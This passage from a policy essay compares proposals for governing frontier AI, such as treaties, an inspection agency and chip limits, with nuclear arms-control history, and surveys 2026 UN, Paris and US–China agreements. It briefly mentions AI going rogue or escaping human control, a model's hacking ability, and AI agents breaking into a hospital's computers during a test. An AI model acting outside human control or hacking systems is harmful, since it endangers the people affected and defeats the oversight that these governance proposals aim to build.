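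Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence altogether. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act before another warning shot. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has called for a treaty banning superintelligence. Such a treaty would need a definition that inspectors could apply before the system existed, since a company might build one without knowing it. The treaty would probably have to forbid something inspectors could detect earlier, such as training above a set amount of compute or using AI to improve AI.

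*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points to the world's experience with dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than the IAEA. OPCW inspectors visit private factories that make dual-use products, and by 2023 the organisation had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared. But the treaty it enforces defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A factory may hold many toxic chemicals if they are for peaceful use and the quantities fit that use. A similar definition for AI would not cover an unintended weapon capability, because the company that developed it could truthfully say its purpose was peaceful.

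### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, a committee that included Oppenheimer proposed a way to avoid having to judge governments' purposes. Its report to the US government, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected the idea of banning bombs and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban. As long as governments ran their own enrichment plants, it argued, inspectors would have to guess at the motives behind activities that looked the same whether or not they were peaceful. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Opening a national enrichment plant would itself be a violation, whatever the plant was for.

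Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed that governments ban and destroy all bombs first and that the veto stay in place.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to foreigners while only the United States had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviets weren't building some. On 30 December, five days after the Soviets started their first reactor, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had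 no effect because the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council.

An AI treaty would face the same problem of which step comes first. The United States would be reluctant to slow down before inspections worked, and China would be reluctant to admit inspectors while it was behind. The AI version of the 1946 plan would be a single international project with a monopoly on frontier training. Belfield's allied project is a partial version, but it leaves out China, the rival whose cooperation matters most.

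### How the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came about

Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments could keep their bombs but would give some of their uranium to an agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful projects. The Soviet Union was suspicious but joined the negotiations, and a conference of 81 countries approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956. India led the resistance to strong inspections, arguing that they would burden countries that had to import nuclear material and spare those that already had it.

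The International Atomic Energy Agency was weak when it opened in 1957. Its uranium bank never became important, because the great powers preferred to supply their friends directly. Most of its inspection work came 13 years later with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on the treaty's text and submitted identical drafts in August 1967, before they asked most other countries to accept it.

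The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have the technology promise to share it. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

That last promise has no deadline. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, and some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and it has about 12,000 today. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. Many other countries signed partly for reasons other than its terms. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection, and most governments preferred neighbours without nuclear weapons.

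### Whether governments see the same danger

After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but this shared understanding was not enough to save the Baruch Plan, which failed within 17 months. By 1967 the two superpowers also shared an interest in keeping the weapon from other countries. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the Soviets particularly feared a West German one.

The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from criminals and in preventing AI from acting on its own. Brundage thinks rules could start with these interests, since people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk, but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

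It is hard to tell how seriously either government takes this risk. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that someone still needs to make China "properly scared". President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for keeping AI under human control, which suggests that China is already concerned. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains from persuading the leading country to slow down.

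American officials often describe the danger as China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Washington would accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally only if it preserved the American lead, and China would be unlikely to sign it for that reason. If the main danger is an ability that a model's own developer did not expect, the lead offers much less protection, because the leading developer will usually be the first to encounter such an ability.

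### Companies and states

In 1946 the US government owned the country's bomb factories and all its fissile material. Today private companies own the leading AI models, and some of them are asking for more controls on AI. On 23 September 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue addressed the UN Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that badly managed AI could threaten humanity as a whole. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

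Private ownership need not prevent inspection. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then require companies on their territory to let inspectors in, and the OPCW works in much the same way. Belfield adds that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies, because so few can afford a frontier training run.

This works only if a state is willing to impose the obligation. If Belfield's agency had existed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it would have found little federal regulation to certify in the United States, and the country with the most important AI companies would have failed the test in his chip treaty. An agency could accept California's law or the companies' own promises instead, but it would then rely on the developers' judgement of themselves.

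### What members would get in return

Countries joined the nuclear system partly to get reactors, training and fuel. Belfield proposes offering them chips as a similar incentive. This could appeal to many governments, since most countries don't make advanced AI chips and some already worry about being left behind.

The offer is less attractive to China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, which would normally make it want imports. Moonshot would expect to need much longer for each model without overseas computing, so Chinese companies may still want foreign chips more than their orders suggest. But if the Chinese government fears losing its supply in the next dispute, it has a good reason to accept worse domestic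 chips.

Open models also weaken the offer. A country that refused to join could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro and rent or buy the modest number of chips needed to run it. It would lose the chance to train frontier models, but few countries could afford to train them anyway.

Technology given for peaceful purposes can help the recipient build a weapon. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the explosion peaceful. The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on their exports. An AI agency that handed out chips would need to keep checking how they were used for as long as they worked, since chips used to analyse X-rays can later be used to train a model to hack.

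### Who could enforce the rules

Countries have obeyed the nuclear rules partly because stronger countries forced them to. In the 1970s South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to reconsider its support. The United States could do this because South Korea depended on it for protection against North Korea.

The United States and China do not depend on each other in that way, and both can veto Security Council sanctions. An AI treaty would also most need to cover models from these two countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly avoided this difficulty by exempting the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt American and Chinese companies and inspect everyone else, which would be almost useless against an unintended weapon capability in a frontier model.

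The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside a factory in Utah. No international agency was involved. Each side complied because the other could resume building missiles if it caught a violation. Such a threat works for AI only if inspectors notice cheating before it produces a decisive advantage. A treaty between two countries also leaves out everyone else, so it would not replace an agency for long if companies in other countries caught up.

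Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes measures that each country could take alone. Governments would license AI systems and make companies liable for the harm they cause. They would also halt the most dangerous development, above all AI that improves itself, and bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. The last measure would give even a country without an AI industry some influence if its market were large. The European Union could put real pressure on a company this way, but a small country would mostly deprive itself of the product. Market bans also wouldn't affect a model that a company uses only internally.

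### Inspection and crisis

Brundage thinks an international AI agency would need two qualities that, in his view, the IAEA largely has: good access and a reputation for neutrality. The AI agency would need access to chip supply chains and large data centres to check that nobody was removing chips or smuggling out weights. Its reputation would have to be strong enough that rivals accepted its findings. He argues from the 2025 attacks on Iran that even an agency with both qualities can leave a crisis unsolved.

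He gives two reasons why they may not be enough. Rules that everybody accepts tend to cover only the worst risks, so a dispute can arise over something they don't mention. And inspectors can get most of the facts right but miss the one that matters, which he calls the "last mile" problem. An AI agency might easily track the ten largest data centres but have far more trouble with the next hundred. It might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature slowed down automated research.

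*Breakout time is* the time a country would need to build a weapon once it decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the time needed to produce enough nuclear material for a weapon at about a year, so that other governments could respond. Brundage thinks the corresponding time for AI could be months or, for some small but important changes, minutes.

A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a rough idea of the scale. With *N* H100s, each working at 40% of full speed as before, the breakout time in seconds is

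10²⁶ ÷ (*N* × 0.4 × 10¹⁵)

The 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's site at Horinger could finish the forbidden training run in about 36 days. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which is about 14 times as large, could finish it in two and a half days if it used all its chips efficiently on that one run. Monthly inspections would be far too slow for the largest sites, so monitoring would have to be continuous, or something in the hardware would have to prevent the run. To keep the breakout time, meaning the time needed to finish the run, at a year, a treaty would have to limit each group of chips that could be switched to it to about 7,900 H100-equivalents. If the compute needed for the same ability fell sixfold over the next year, the limit would have to fall to 1,300.

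Brundage still thinks an agency could reduce the pressure to drop precautions by reassuring competitors that everyone was meeting basic standards, and that AI systems might one day help with the auditing. He also thinks the attacks might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived, and concludes that inspection needs a political agreement to support it. His claim that the IAEA helped prevent another disaster like Chernobyl is less convincing, because the Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating, although it released much less radioactivity. The IAEA also has no general power to make countries follow its safety standards.

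The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that an agency could do even the basic checking. In October 2026 he told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable, but that verifying one was technically "practically impossible". Advanced projects may be secret, and AI is dual-use, has enormous numbers of users, spreads fast and can be built into many other systems. He also expects the Pentagon's position to matter a great deal.

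Belfield points out that inspectors can monitor training instead of users. This answers much of what Kozyulin says about the spread of AI, at least while frontier training needs enormous sites, but not his point about secrecy. A military that runs its own data centre will not want foreign inspectors there, and a treaty that exempted military sites would not cover the projects that rivals fear most. Methods now being researched for checking what a chip computed without revealing the details may eventually help.

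### What leaders said at the UN

Governments disagreed openly about an agency during the UN's opening week in September 2026. Twenty-two leaders signed an appeal on 21 September, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and they ask governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

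The list of leaders behind the appeal covers 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Aguirre counts 22, but two of the leaders are Finnish and one heads the European Commission. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on the list as published, though others could still join. The appeal was therefore a commitment to investigate creating an institution, made by governments that mostly do not host the leading developers.

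The next day, in his last address to world leaders, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

France turned some of these ideas into a declaration at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four people from civil society groups as its first signatories. They committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the initial list.

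Standard test reports would make it easier to compare developers. The declaration also supports independent testing overseen by national authorities, but those authorities would need domestic laws to compel a company that refused testing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States.

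When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel with a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference would matter in a treaty, because a ban on superintelligence would be much narrower than a ban on AI.

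Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish some basic protections and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

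Trump's rejection of a global regulator is compatible with his willingness to deal directly with China. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise settled the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, but the American and Chinese leaders have so far produced nothing comparable to a draft treaty.

Bessent announced the most specific result the day after the Shenzhen meeting, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions", but later referred to "major" military actions, which would leave smaller strikes to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any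 decision to use nuclear weapons. Both concern deliberate military action, so neither would have applied to Mythos Preview's hacking ability or the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Measure | Who supports it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | UN General Assembly | Adopted; no inspection powers |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Agreed in September |
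| Human involvement in military AI decisions | United States and China, according to Bessent | Announced; no published method of checking |
| Common framework for testing frontier models | Six governments and ten companies at first | Signed in Paris; still to be built |
| International institution for standards and verification | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | A request that UN members explore it |
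| Agency with inspectors, or a chip treaty | Belfield and others | Proposal |
| US–China deal to delay superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Proposal |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Fukuyama and others | Proposal |

The incident channel is the agreed measure most relevant to unintended weapons. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers during a test, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Beijing could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. But the channel can help only if the company tells its government what happened, the government is willing to admit the accident to its main rival, and the rival believes the explanation.
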